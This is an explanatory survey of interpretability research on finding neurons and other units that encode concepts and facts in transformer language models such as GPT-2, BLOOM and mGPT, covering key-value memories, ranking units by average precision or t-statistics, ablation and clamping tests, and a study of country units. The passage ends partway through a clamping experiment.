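# Locating and interpreting the units that encode knowledge in transformer language models

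## What is a unit, and what would it mean for one to encode knowledge?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Given "The capital of France is", a reasonably good model ranks "Paris" first, so some of its millions or billions of learned numbers must connect the two names. Localisation research tries to find which parts of the model make such connections. Researchers record the numbers a model computes while it processes text, score each one for its connection to a country, a person or a single fact, and keep the few that score highest. They often say that these "encode" the knowledge, but they use that word for several different claims, which are supported by very different evidence.

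"Unit" is a neutral name for any single number inside a running model that a method can rank. The unit is usually a neuron. That term has a precise meaning in the transformer, the design of nearly all current language models.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI family on which many of these experiments run, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Each token becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,280 in GPT-2 Large. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer makes two additions:

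new stream = old stream + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model scores every token in the vocabulary by comparing that token's vector with the stream at the final token, then turns the scores into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, we can estimate how much each part of it contributed to the score for "Paris".

Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. A head working at "is" gives each earlier token a weight, takes transformed information mostly from the tokens with the largest weights, and adds the result to the stream at "is". A feed-forward layer, or MLP, works on one position at a time. In GPT-2 it expands the vector to four times its width, passes each element through a simple nonlinear function, and projects the result back to the original width.

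A neuron is one element of that expanded, hidden vector. It comes with an input vector k and an output vector v, both as long as the residual stream. If x is the vector that enters the layer and f the nonlinear function, then

activation = f(x · k), and the neuron adds activation × v to the stream.

The product x · k is large when x points the same way as k, so k determines which inputs activate the neuron, and v determines what the neuron contributes when active. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) calls k the read row and v the write column. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) also defines a neuron as a pair of vectors, one to detect a pattern and one to write a response. The activation changes with every token, while k and v stay fixed once training ends. Any knowledge the model has before it receives a prompt must therefore be stored in fixed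 numbers like these.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave the best-known account of what these pairs of vectors do. They started from a resemblance. An older design, the neural memory, stores pairs of keys and values, compares an input with every key, and returns the sum of the values, each weighted by how well its key matched. A feed-forward layer does almost exactly this:

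output = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + …

A feed-forward layer differs from a neural memory only in that the memory scales its weights to add up to one. If we read the layer this way, k is a key that matches a pattern in the text so far, and v is a value that favours the words likely to come next. Feed-forward layers also hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, so they are a natural place to look for stored facts.

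To test the account, Geva and her co-authors sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, they retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated it most, and asked graduate students to find patterns that at least three of the 25 shared. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. A neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows. Patterns in layers 1 to 9 mostly involved shared wording, while those in higher layers more often involved shared topics. The average neuron had 3.6 patterns, so many neurons may be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

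The evidence about values is weaker. The same experimenters converted each v into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether its top token matched the word that followed the text that most activated the neuron. The match rate was near zero up to layer 10 and then rose to 3.5%. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the link is real, but more than 96% of neurons failed this test of the simplest account, in which a neuron detects a pattern and promotes the next word. One possible reason is that lower layers do not yet use the same coordinates as the output vocabulary.

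A layer's output also depends on many neurons at once. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual neuron in it. Each "memory" is therefore one small term in the sum that forms the layer's output. The key-value account has lasted nonetheless, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares it with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active features. It finds the keys and values nearly as interpretable as those features.

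### From "France" to "Paris"

In the prompt "The capital of France is", the model reads "France" at one position but predicts the answer at "is", so information about France must move between the two. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) traces most of this process in GPT-2 Medium to two steps. First, feed-forward layers, especially the first one, build up the vector at "France". Then a few heads in later layers attend from "is" to "France" and raise the capital's score.

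*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) found much the same order across about 1,200 facts of many kinds in the largest GPT-2. As the vector at the subject's last token passes through the layers, it gains associations, until close to half of its 50 top-ranked tokens are words connected with the subject. Cancelling the feed-forward updates in ten consecutive early layers cut that share by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30%. Information from the relation ("the capital of") reaches the final token first, followed by information from the subject. Blocking the final token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. The answer was the top token of at least one attention update in 68.2% of the queries, and of at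 least one feed-forward update in 31.3%.

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) describes a different division of labour in GPT-2 small, based on tests of 15 countries with 15 wordings of the capital question. Two heads, in layers 9 and 10, carry the country's name to the final position. "France" becomes visible there at layer 9, and "Paris" overtakes it at layer 10. In their account, a late feed-forward layer does much of the conversion by adding a component that shifts the residual stream from the country toward its capital. One of the two heads also does some of the conversion, since its weights produce some capital cities when given only the vector of a country's name. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) adds heads that attend to the relation and ignore the subject. On this prompt, such a head would raise the scores of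 many capitals, including Rome and Madrid as well as Paris.

Researchers have not settled where in the computation a model given "The capital of France is" retrieves "Paris", and the answer may vary with the model. A ranking of neurons therefore depends on where their activations are recorded. Recording at "France" will tend to find units that add information associated with the country, while recording at "is" will tend to find units that promote a particular answer. A search confined to neurons will also miss attention heads.

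### How many units there are

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2022), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, use a broader definition of a unit. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, or blocks, and a residual stream 1,280 numbers wide. They count each output of four linear maps in every block as a unit, which gives 9 × 1,280 = 11,520 units per block.

| Where the units come from | Per block | In 36 blocks |
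|---|---|---|
| Attention: queries, keys and values | 3,840 | 138,240 |
| Attention: output | 1,280 | 46,080 |
| Feed-forward: hidden vector | 5,120 | 184,320 |
| Feed-forward: output | 1,280 | 46,080 |
| Total | 11,520 | 414,720 |

Attention also has keys and values, but they are not the k and v of the memory account. Suau et al. call all of these units neurons. In the stricter sense, only the 184,320 units in the hidden vectors are neurons, because only they each have their own input vector and output vector. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) lists the same hidden width, 5,120, for a GPT-2-style model of this size. The units outside the hidden vectors are single coordinates of longer vectors, and a high rank for one of them does not support an explanation in terms of keys and values.

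Most methods score units one at a time because there are too many sets of units to test them all. There are about 1.28 × 10¹³⁶ ways to choose 30 units out of 414,720. These methods may therefore miss a unit that matters only in combination with others.

### Four meanings of "encodes"

Suppose a search returns a unit and someone reports that it encodes France. That could be any of four claims:

1. Detection: the unit's activation distinguishes text about France from other text.
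2. Necessity: removing the unit harms the model's recall of facts about France.
3. Sufficiency: activating the unit is enough to produce that recall.
4. Storage: the unit's weights hold the fact, for instance that the capital is Paris.

Philosophers and neuroscientists have long debated a similar distinction. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful, whether its format is usable, and whether the system actually uses it. A state can meet the first three conditions without affecting behaviour. Claims of detection are about information, claims of necessity and sufficiency are about use, and claims of storage are about the weights rather than any temporary state.

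**Detection** needs only labelled text. Suau and his co-authors call a unit an expert when its activation separates sentences that contain a concept from sentences that do not, and they score the separation with average precision, a number between 0 and 1. This is a very simple case of probing, which is training a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict a property from a model's activations. As Baker and colleagues explain, a successful linear probe is evidence that the information is present in a form other parts of the model could easily use. It does not show that they use it. A failed probe does not show that the information is absent either. For example, the output of the retina carries the identity of the object in view, but no linear classifier can extract it.

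A detector may also respond to something other than what its label names. Yona and colleagues mapped 200 entities to neurons in the model Qwen2.5-7B. One neuron ranks first for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and another ranks first for both Troy and Helen of Troy. A neuron labelled "Madrid" based on prompts about the city might respond to the string of letters, to the place, or to anything connected with it.

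In a pool this large, some units will also seem to work by chance. If one useless unit in 10,000 happened to separate a given set of sentences well, a search through 414,720 units would return about 41 of them. The remedy is to choose the units on one set of examples and test them on a separate, held-out set. For example, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for groups of neurons on ten million prompts and tested the groups on ten million more. The other claims also need held-out testing wherever a researcher has tuned a setting to get an effect.

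Testing **necessity** requires an intervention. Ablating a unit means removing its contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and sometimes by substituting its value from an unrelated text. Oskin compared these replacements on a small GPT-2-style model and found that the choice changed the share of altered predictions by at most seven percentage points. Controls matter more. Removing the same number of random units should have little effect, and removing the chosen units should leave facts about other countries intact. Attribution, which estimates each unit's contribution without removing anything, cannot replace ablation. When Oskin removed the components with the largest contributions, the predicted token's score fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of those contributions, because the removal changed what the remaining components computed. A knowledge neuron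 is one to which an attribution method assigns a large share of the probability of a correct answer, so it is only a candidate for necessity until someone ablates it.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a unit does nothing because ablating it alone does no harm. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them does almost no damage, but the group is necessary. Removing all six changed the probability of the model's first choice by 0.42 on average, where the mean probability had been 0.57.

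Some tests do more than remove a neuron's activation. Yona and colleagues multiplied the activation of a neuron linked to Barack Obama by −3, and a normalised score for recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. By a similar criterion, 131 of their 200 neurons had a selective effect. The selectivity is impressive, but reversing a neuron's sign makes it counteract the answer, which may harm recall more than removing the neuron would. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the neuron is necessary than a drop of the same size from plain ablation would be.

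Testing **sufficiency** requires the opposite intervention, clamping, which means holding a unit at a chosen activation whatever the input. Suau and his co-authors clamped the top-ranked units for a concept to their average activation on sentences that contain it. With 60 units clamped for "bird", GPT-2 Large continued "Once upon a time" with text about an invasion of house sparrows, and with 200 it broke down into repeating the word. The clamped units were sufficient to produce a topic, but recalling a fact is a stricter standard, since a model can write at length about France without giving its capital when asked.

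Yona and colleagues came closer to that standard. They replaced the name in a question with "X", set the vector at X to the average over many entities, and then set the activation of the neuron they had linked to the missing name. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name in place, its top five guesses included the first token of a correct answer 63.3% of the time. The rate was 1.8% with the average vector alone, and the same with a neuron linked to a different entity. For each entity, they tried nine activation strengths and reported the best result, which they acknowledge can inflate the score. Fixing the strength in advance on held-out questions would show by how much.

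Whether a set of units is enough also depends on what else in the model is active. Some researchers test sufficiency by keeping a few units and silencing the others. On ordinary next-word predictions, Oskin could typically keep eight of the 46,080 components at the final position, zero the rest there, and still get the same token, while earlier positions computed normally. Eight random components never produced the same token in 115 predictions. But a sufficient set need not be necessary. A second search from a random starting point usually found a different sufficient set, and about a fifth of the time the two sets had no components in common.

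**Storage** is the hardest claim to establish. A fact outlasts any one prompt, so the weights must hold it somewhere, and according to *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), there is strong evidence that feed-forward layers are one place where facts are stored. That evidence concerns whole layers, though, and a single neuron can pass every test above without holding the fact. Suppose a neuron in an early layer signals "this is France" and an attention head in a later layer maps France to Paris. Ablating the neuron destroys the answer and clamping it may restore it, even though the head stores the link between the two names. This could happen in real models, since Geva and colleagues examined the weights of attention heads in the largest GPT-2 and found a head that maps the subject to the answer in 30.2% of the cases where attention had produced the answer.

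One successful test, whether by editing or by causal tracing, does not prove that a unit stores a fact. Editing changes the weights at the suspected site to see whether the fact changes. Causal tracing garbles the prompt and then restores internal states one by one to see which of them bring the answer back. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found no statistical correlation between the tracing results and where edits succeeded. Edits to early and middle feed-forward layers worked well even for facts that tracing placed elsewhere. Either tracing does not find where a fact is stored, or an edit can override a fact from somewhere else. Direct evidence would be a reading of the association from the unit's own k and v, together with a change to those weights that alters this fact and leaves neighbouring facts unchanged.

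A single neuron can store an association. Oskin wrote one that the model lacked into a spare neuron, deriving both of the neuron's vectors from the model's existing weights. The target word rose from 578th place to first, while prediction error on held-out text increased by a quarter of one percent. This does not establish whether ordinary training also stores facts in single neurons.

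## How do labelled sentences pick out the units for a concept?

To claim that a unit detects a concept, a researcher needs labelled text and a rule for scoring units on it. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020) proposed a simple rule in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* and developed it further in their 2022 work on GPT-2. The researcher runs the model once over two sets of sentences and gets a ranking of every unit, without training a classifier or computing gradients.

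### From two sets of sentences to a ranking

The method defines a concept only by example, using a positive set of sentences that contain the concept and a negative set of sentences that do not. A concept can be as broad as sport or as narrow as one sense of a word, so "note" the reminder and "note" the musical pitch can have separate sets. Suau and his co-authors used OneSec, a collection of Wikipedia sentences that each have one word labelled with its sense from WordNet, a database of English word senses. They assembled 1,641 concepts, with 100 to 1,000 sentences in each set.

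The next step is to run every sentence through the model and record every unit at every token. A sentence of 20 tokens gives 20 activations for each of the 414,720 units in GPT-2 Large, or about 8.3 million numbers. Sentences differ in length, so the method keeps only a unit's largest activation in each one:

u = max(z₁, z₂, …, z_T)

Here z₁ is the unit's activation on the first token and T is the number of tokens. Taking the maximum, called max-pooling, suits concepts that occupy only a word or two, because an average over the sentence would dilute a strong response to "smoke" with weak responses to the other tokens. However, a single high activation on an unrelated token can determine a sentence's score, and long sentences make this more likely. Max-pooling also tends to miss a unit that marks a concept by falling below its usual activation.

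Each unit now has one number per sentence, so we can use it as a classifier for the concept without further training. We choose a threshold and predict that every sentence scoring above it contains the concept. Precision is the share of those sentences that do contain it. Recall is the share of all sentences containing the concept that score above the threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision.

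Average precision (AP) removes the need to choose. Sort the sentences from the highest activation to the lowest, and let r₁, r₂, …, r_P be the ranks of the P positive ones. Then

AP = (1/P) × (1/r₁ + 2/r₂ + … + P/r_P)

Each term in the brackets is the precision at the point where the next positive sentence turns up, and their average is the area under the precision-recall curve. Suppose we have 4 sentences about France and 12 about other things, and two units rank them as follows:

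| Unit | Ranks of the positives | Precision at each | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/5 | 0.89 |
| B | 2, 5, 9, 14 | 1/2, 2/5, 3/9, 4/14 | 0.38 |

Unit A has an AP slightly below 1 because one negative sentence ranks third. The other 11 negatives all rank below the last positive, so their order doesn't affect the AP. Unit B is useless for detecting the concept, since a random order of these 16 sentences gives an AP of 0.37 on average.

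In a large set of sentences, a unit that ranks them at random has an average precision (AP) close to the share that are positive. This is about 0.1 if 100 of 1,100 sentences are positive and about 0.5 if half are. An AP of 0.6 could therefore be impressive for one concept and poor for another.

Sixteen sentences would also be far too few in practice. A random ranking puts all four positives on top once in 1,820 times. If every unit in GPT-2 Large ranked the sentences at random, independently of the others, about 228 would still reach an AP of 1. With a hundred positive and a hundred negative sentences, the chance of even one unit doing so is negligible.

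Finally, the researcher sorts the units by AP and keeps the top k as experts, where k is the researcher's choice. The researcher can instead keep every unit that reaches a chosen AP, which lets the number of experts vary. In RoBERTa-Large, a model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text, seven of the 221,184 units had an AP of at least 0.95 for the typical single-sense concept.

This procedure takes little compute. According to Suau and colleagues, it takes about 37 seconds per concept for GPT-2 with one graphics processor, or 113 seconds without. Most of that time is spent running about 1,500 sentences through the model, and computing AP for every unit takes another 13 seconds. They estimated that processing all 1,641 concepts, about 2.5 million sentences, would take a little over six hours on one processor with the smaller model BERT.

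### How well the best units do

In GPT-2 Large, the best unit for "smoke" has an AP of 0.9999, so the sentences about smoke rank above the others almost without exception. The best unit for "work", in the sense of something a person has made, has an AP of 0.8508, and the best for "time" only 0.7439. Fewer than 30 of the 1,344 concepts of this type have a best AP below 0.9. The best units for countries have high APs, with 0.9987 for Brazil, 0.9977 for Israel, 0.9926 for China and 0.9859 for France.

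The winning units were selected and scored on the same sentences, so they would probably score slightly lower on held-out ones. Errors in the OneSec labels, by contrast, lower these scores, because even a perfect detector of smoke would score worse if some sentences were mislabelled.

A more serious problem is that the negative sentences for these concepts never contain the keyword, so a unit that responds only to the word "smoke" would get a perfect score. Suau and colleagues therefore built 297 homograph concepts, in which the positive and negative sentences contain the same word in different senses. For these concepts, the best APs in GPT-2 Large range from 0.9984 for "killer" (a cause of death, as opposed to a murderer) to 0.2936 for "surprise" (the event, as opposed to the feeling).

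Some units may score well by detecting capitalization rather than meaning. One unit separates china the porcelain from China the country with an AP of 0.978, but a capital letter is usually enough to tell them apart. The best AP for distinguishing the writer Anatole France from the country, where both names are capitalized, is 0.557. These low scores show that no single unit distinguishes the two senses well, not that the model confuses them. Suau and his co-authors suggest that homographs may need a set of units.

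The locations of the experts fit this reading. At a cut-off of 0.95, the early layers of GPT-2 Large detect the most single-sense concepts, but few homographs have an expert in the first blocks. We would expect this if early units respond mainly to particular words, as Geva and her co-authors found.

Most of the experts are neurons in the strict sense. The hidden vectors of the feed-forward layers detect about 3.5 times as many concepts as the attention queries, keys and values, although they contain only a third more units. They detect over ten times as many concepts as either of the two output maps, each of which has a quarter as many units.

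### From detecting a concept to writing about it

AP measures how a unit responds to text that the model reads. Suau and his co-authors had a reason to think that the same units also influence what the model writes. Let x be a piece of text and c a concept. By the rules of conditional probability,

p(x | c) ∝ p(c | x) × p(x)

The left side is the probability of the text given that it contains the concept. On the right, p(x) is the ordinary probability of the text, which is higher for fluent and plausible sentences, and p(c | x) is the probability that the text contains the concept, which a detector estimates. Geoffrey Hinton calls this kind of combination a product of experts. Because the two factors are multiplied, the result is high only when both are reasonably high.

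Suppose a story about a sparrow has an ordinary probability p(x) of 0.001 and a 0.9 chance of counting as text about birds, while a story about a teacher has values of 0.005 and 0.02. The products are 0.0009 and 0.0001. The sparrow story is ordinarily one fifth as likely as the teacher story, but it is nine times as likely once the text has to be about birds. A text that just repeats "bird" would score high on any detector, but its p(x) is tiny, which keeps the product small.

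Earlier methods for steering a language model took p(c | x) from a separate network. Suau and his co-authors hypothesised that the language model already contains this factor in its expert units. Each word a language model produces becomes part of its input, and text about football makes further words about football more likely. Some part of the model must therefore detect the topic and pass that information on, and the units that detect football best are natural candidates. Clamping these units to their values on football text should then have much the same effect as putting football into the prompt.

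The equation is correct, but it holds for any generator of text, whatever happens inside it. It therefore does not show that p(c | x) exists as a separate quantity in the model, or that the units with the highest AP compute it. AP evaluates a neuron's input vector k but not its output vector v. The product of experts gives a reason to try clamping, but evidence for the hypothesis has to come from the results of clamping.

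### Comparing averages instead of ranks

Neuroscientists have a similar selection problem. To find the brain areas that process language, they record activity while a person reads sentences and then lists of non-words, and keep the areas where the two differ most. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, carried this technique over to language models. Its score for a unit is the t-statistic:

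t = (m₊ − m₋) / √(s₊²/n₊ + s₋²/n₋)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the unit's average activations in the two conditions, s₊ and s₋ the standard deviations, and n₊ and n₋ the numbers of sentences. The top of the fraction is the difference between the averages, and the bottom is the uncertainty in that difference.

The t-statistic and AP can rank the same unit very differently. For example, a unit might have activations near 1 on 4 positive sentences, near 0 on 11 negative sentences, and 20 on one other negative sentence. Only that last sentence is out of order, so AP is still 0.68. But its activation raises the average of the negatives to about 1.7, which makes t negative and puts the unit far down the ranking by t.

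A small but steady shift in a unit's activations can produce a high t-statistic but an AP close to chance. If the activations are 0.3 standard deviations higher on 1,000 positive sentences than on 1,000 negative ones, t is about 6.7, far more than chance would produce. AP is only about 0.57, where a useless unit would score 0.5. AP is high when the unit can sort individual sentences, while the t-statistic is high when the averages differ reliably, even if the two groups overlap too much for the unit to sort them well.

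In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) used the t-statistic to pick out units for grammar in seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Their main test material, BLiMP, has 1,000 pairs of English sentences for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. The sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical, as with "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". They took the absolute value of each unit's activation on the last token, computed t between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and kept the top 1% of units. These units are coordinates of the residual stream, not neurons. GPT-2 XL has 76,800 of them, so the top 1% is 768.

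How activations are recorded may matter as much as which statistic is used. Recording at the last token suits grammar because the model has processed the whole sentence by then, but it would miss a unit that responds to "France" mid-sentence and then stops responding. Max-pooling over the tokens would detect that unit. Taking absolute values lets strongly negative activations count, but it hides any unit that stays near +2 on every grammatical sentence and near −2 on every ungrammatical one. Such a unit separates the two sets perfectly, but its t-statistic is about zero once the signs are removed.

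To check that the selection was stable, Kryvosheieva and her co-authors split the pairs for each phenomenon in half and ranked the units separately on each half. Between 63% and 95% of the units selected on one half were also selected on the other. When they used only grammatical sentences and falsely labelled half of them "ungrammatical", the overlap fell to 1.03%, almost exactly the level expected by chance. Outlier units with large activations on every text therefore cannot explain the stability.

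They then tested whether the selected units were necessary by setting them to zero and measuring how often the model still preferred the grammatical sentence, on the half of the pairs not used for selection. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for the same number of random units. The drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma. Zeroing the top 5% of units lowered accuracy by 15.2 points, but zeroing as many random units lowered it by 12.7, so most of the damage no longer depended on which units they removed. The phenomena with the most stable units were not the ones most affected by ablation, which shows that a unit can detect a phenomenon consistently without being important to the model's choice.

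Agreement is the matching of forms, such as a singular subject with a singular verb. The main finding was that the units for different types of agreement overlapped by 15% to 23% on average, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and other phenomena. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena. In Gemma, the units for agreement in English overlapped with those for Russian by about 10% and with those for Chinese by about 2%, and across 57 languages the overlap tended to be larger when the grammars were more similar.

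In one control, Kryvosheieva and her co-authors replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but broke no rule of grammar. The units that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. They stress that this is lower than the overlap between types of agreement, but it is higher than the overlap between agreement and the rest of grammar, so some of the shared units may respond to any unexpected word.

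The same approach has failed on broader abilities. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) searched 11 language models and 5 vision-language models for units involved in reasoning about other people's beliefs and for units involved in mathematics. To find the first set, they compared ten stories about a person with a false belief to ten about an outdated photograph. To find the second, they compared hard sums to easy ones.

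Removing the top 1% of units did not harm performance significantly more than removing random units. On one mathematics test, removing the lowest-ranked units did significantly more damage than removing the highest-ranked. Removing the units from the arithmetic contrast also harmed performance on the belief tasks more than removing the units from the belief contrast. Each condition had only ten stories, and the stories differ in many more ways than the two sentences in a BLiMP pair, so these results may be due more to the contrasts than to the t-statistic.

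### What a score for one unit leaves out

AP and the t-statistic score each unit separately, so they can miss information that is easy to extract from two units together. Suppose one unit's activation is the sum of a weak signal for France and a strong effect of sentence length, and a second unit's activation is the length effect alone. The first unit has a poor AP because length scrambles its ranking of the sentences, and the second has an AP at chance level. Subtracting the second activation from the first leaves a clean signal for France, and a neuron in a later layer could easily do this with its input vector. Yet no ranking of single units would select the second unit, because it responds only to length.

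The opposite risk is redundancy. The top 30 units may be near copies of one another and so supply little more evidence than one would. Suau and colleagues acknowledge that taking the top k treats the units as independent. They checked the ranking by clamping successive groups of 30 units for "man" or "woman" and measuring the probability of the matching pronoun. The top 30 had the strongest effect. The effect generally weakened further down the list but rose again at ranks 121 to 150 in one test and 91 to 120 in the other. Either AP ranked some effective units too low, or the units work in combinations that a ranking cannot represent.

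The obvious remedy is to train a linear classifier on many neurons at once and rank them by their weights, as *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) does. However, the classifier may learn the task from the labels instead of revealing what the model represents. The usual safeguard is a control task with arbitrary labels. If the classifier learns those just as well, its success on the real labels is weak evidence of what the model represents.

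A joint classifier doesn't necessarily find the neurons that matter most to the model. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) compares rankings from trained classifiers with a much simpler ranking, which scores each neuron by how far its values differ between labels. In experiments that modified the top neurons from each ranking, the simple score tended to be better than the classifiers at finding neurons that the model uses. A good classifier needs neurons that are informative together, but the model may rely on different ones.

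It is hard to say which ranking is best without a known right answer. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) notes that the field has neither a standard measure nor a benchmark for comparing methods, and proposes a form of voting that scores each method by how compatible its neurons are with those other methods select. This can identify a method that disagrees with the rest, but methods that share a bias would also agree with one another.

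## What do the units for countries show about a multilingual model's geography?

Countries suit the expert-unit method because the results can be checked against a map. If the units that detect Peru mostly coincide with those that detect Chile, and rarely with those that detect Latvia, readers can compare that pattern with the countries' actual locations. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) had already compared whole representations of city and country names with the real map, and found limited geographic information, with larger models doing best. *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models* (Faisal and Anastasopoulos, 2023) studied single units instead. It ranked units by AP for up to 69 countries, compared the top-ranked units across countries, and then clamped them to see which countries the models wrote about.

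A Spanish speaker in Peru might ask a language model for text about local life and get text that drifts toward the United States. The researchers wanted to know whether this drift starts in the model's units or appears only when it generates text.

### The sentences and the models

Each country has a positive set of 100 news sentences that mention it and a negative set of 300 that do not, so a useless unit has an AP of about 0.25. Faisal and Anastasopoulos took the sentences from recent articles on Google News, which the models could not have seen in training. They built 31 datasets in 13 languages, with 43 to 69 countries in each:

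| Type | Datasets | Source of the sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original news | 21 | Outlets in 21 places, from the United States to Tanzania |
| Translations | 8 | The US dataset, put through Google Translate |
| Masked | 1 | The US dataset with names hidden |
| Incoherent | 1 | Random English text in place of the US news |

When a country had fewer than 100 distinct sentences, the researchers repeated some to fill its positive set, so those sets contain less evidence than their size suggests. The negative sentences come from news about subjects such as cars and sport in the US dataset, and from news about other countries in the other 20 news datasets.

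The three models are GPT-2 Medium, an English model, and two multilingual models, BLOOM-560m and mGPT. BLOOM-560m is the smallest BLOOM model, with 560 million parameters. mGPT has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on text in 61 languages (Shliazhko, Fenogenova and colleagues, *mGPT*, 2022).

### From expert units to a map

For each country, Faisal and Anastasopoulos kept the top 10 or the top 50 units in every layer. mGPT has 24 layers, so 50 per layer gives each country a set of 1,200 units. They then compared every pair of countries with the Jaccard similarity, the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union:

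J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two sets of 50 units that share 20 have 80 distinct units between them, so J = 20/80 = 0.25. J ranges from 0 for sets with no units in common to 1 for identical sets.

The 69 countries give 2,346 pairwise similarities, too many to read off a diagram. The researchers reduced them to a minimum spanning tree, which connects all the countries with the fewest possible links, 68, and the smallest total length. Length must mean dissimilarity, for instance 1 − J, so that the tree keeps links between countries with similar units. The researchers also ran the Louvain method, which groups the countries into clusters with many links inside and few between them.

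They defined a neighbourhood score to measure how well the tree matches real geography. Let d be the number of a country's links in the tree that lead to countries it borders by land or sea. The country's score is its own d plus the d of each bordering country it is linked to, and the tree's score is the sum over all countries. For example, a tree might link five countries in a chain: Sweden, Argentina, Chile, Peru, Brazil.

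| Country | Links that match a border | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | Argentina, Peru | 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 |
| Peru | Chile, Brazil | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 |
| Argentina | Chile | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Brazil | Peru | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Sweden | none | 0 |

The total is 16. Argentina and Brazil share a border, but this adds nothing to the total because the tree doesn't link them directly. The second step is meant to reward correct neighbourhoods as well as correct pairs. Faisal and Anastasopoulos tried other numbers of steps and saw similar trends.

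Two trees with equally many correct links can get quite different scores, because the formula favours correct links that meet at the same country. A country's d enters the total once for the country itself and once more for each of its d real neighbours, so the total is the sum of d + d² over all countries. Four correct links add 16 if they join four separate pairs, but 28 if they all meet at one country. This may have affected the results, because Sweden, Hungary, Slovakia and Poland are among the ten best-connected countries in all three models. Hungary alone has land borders with six other countries on the list. The results are also percentages, while the formula gives a total, and the text does not explain the conversion.

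### English against other languages

With the US dataset in English, about half of the countries in each model's tree were connected to real neighbours within two steps. In BLOOM's tree, the Latin American, African and European countries form fairly clear blocks, and Bangladesh, India and Pakistan are grouped together. Australia, New Zealand and Canada are also grouped together, which is hard to explain by geography alone because Canada is far from the other two, though it shares a language and a history with them. The researchers describe the connected countries as close "geographically or culturally".

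To compare languages fairly, Faisal and Anastasopoulos used translations of the same stories to identify the units for each language. English and French scored highest. In the multilingual models, Russian, Greek and Korean scored less than half as high. The researchers concluded that geographic knowledge is unevenly distributed across a model's languages.

BLOOM's low scores in Russian, Greek and Korean have a simpler explanation. Its training corpus covers 46 natural languages (*BLOOM*, 2022), and *BLOOM+1* (Yong, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022) lists these three among the languages left out. A model trained on very little Korean will have few units that respond to the Korean name for Peru, however much it has learned about Peru from English text. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about how a multilingual model shares its knowledge across languages.

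mGPT did train on all three, so its low scores are more interesting. Part of the gap may still be a matter of spelling. French uses the same alphabet as English and often writes a country's name the same way ("Canada", "Portugal", "Ghana"), so some of its advantage may come from units that respond to those strings in either language.

The difference in training languages also complicates the comparison between the two models. On the translated datasets, mGPT's neighbourhood scores were 23.5% higher than BLOOM's, and the gap was wider on news originally written in different languages. But three of the eight translations were into languages that BLOOM never trained on, and mGPT has more than twice as many parameters. Both models trained on English, and their scores on the English data were similar.

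### What the models wrote about

In the second half of the study, the researchers clamped one country's expert units and had the model continue a prompt that named a country. For example, they clamped the units for Argentina and had BLOOM continue "In Colombia,". They did this for every pairing of 67 clamped and 67 prompted countries, generating five sentences from each of five prompt templates, for a total of 112,225 sentences per dataset. Software then linked each person, place or organisation in the output to an entry in the Wikidata database, and from there to a country.

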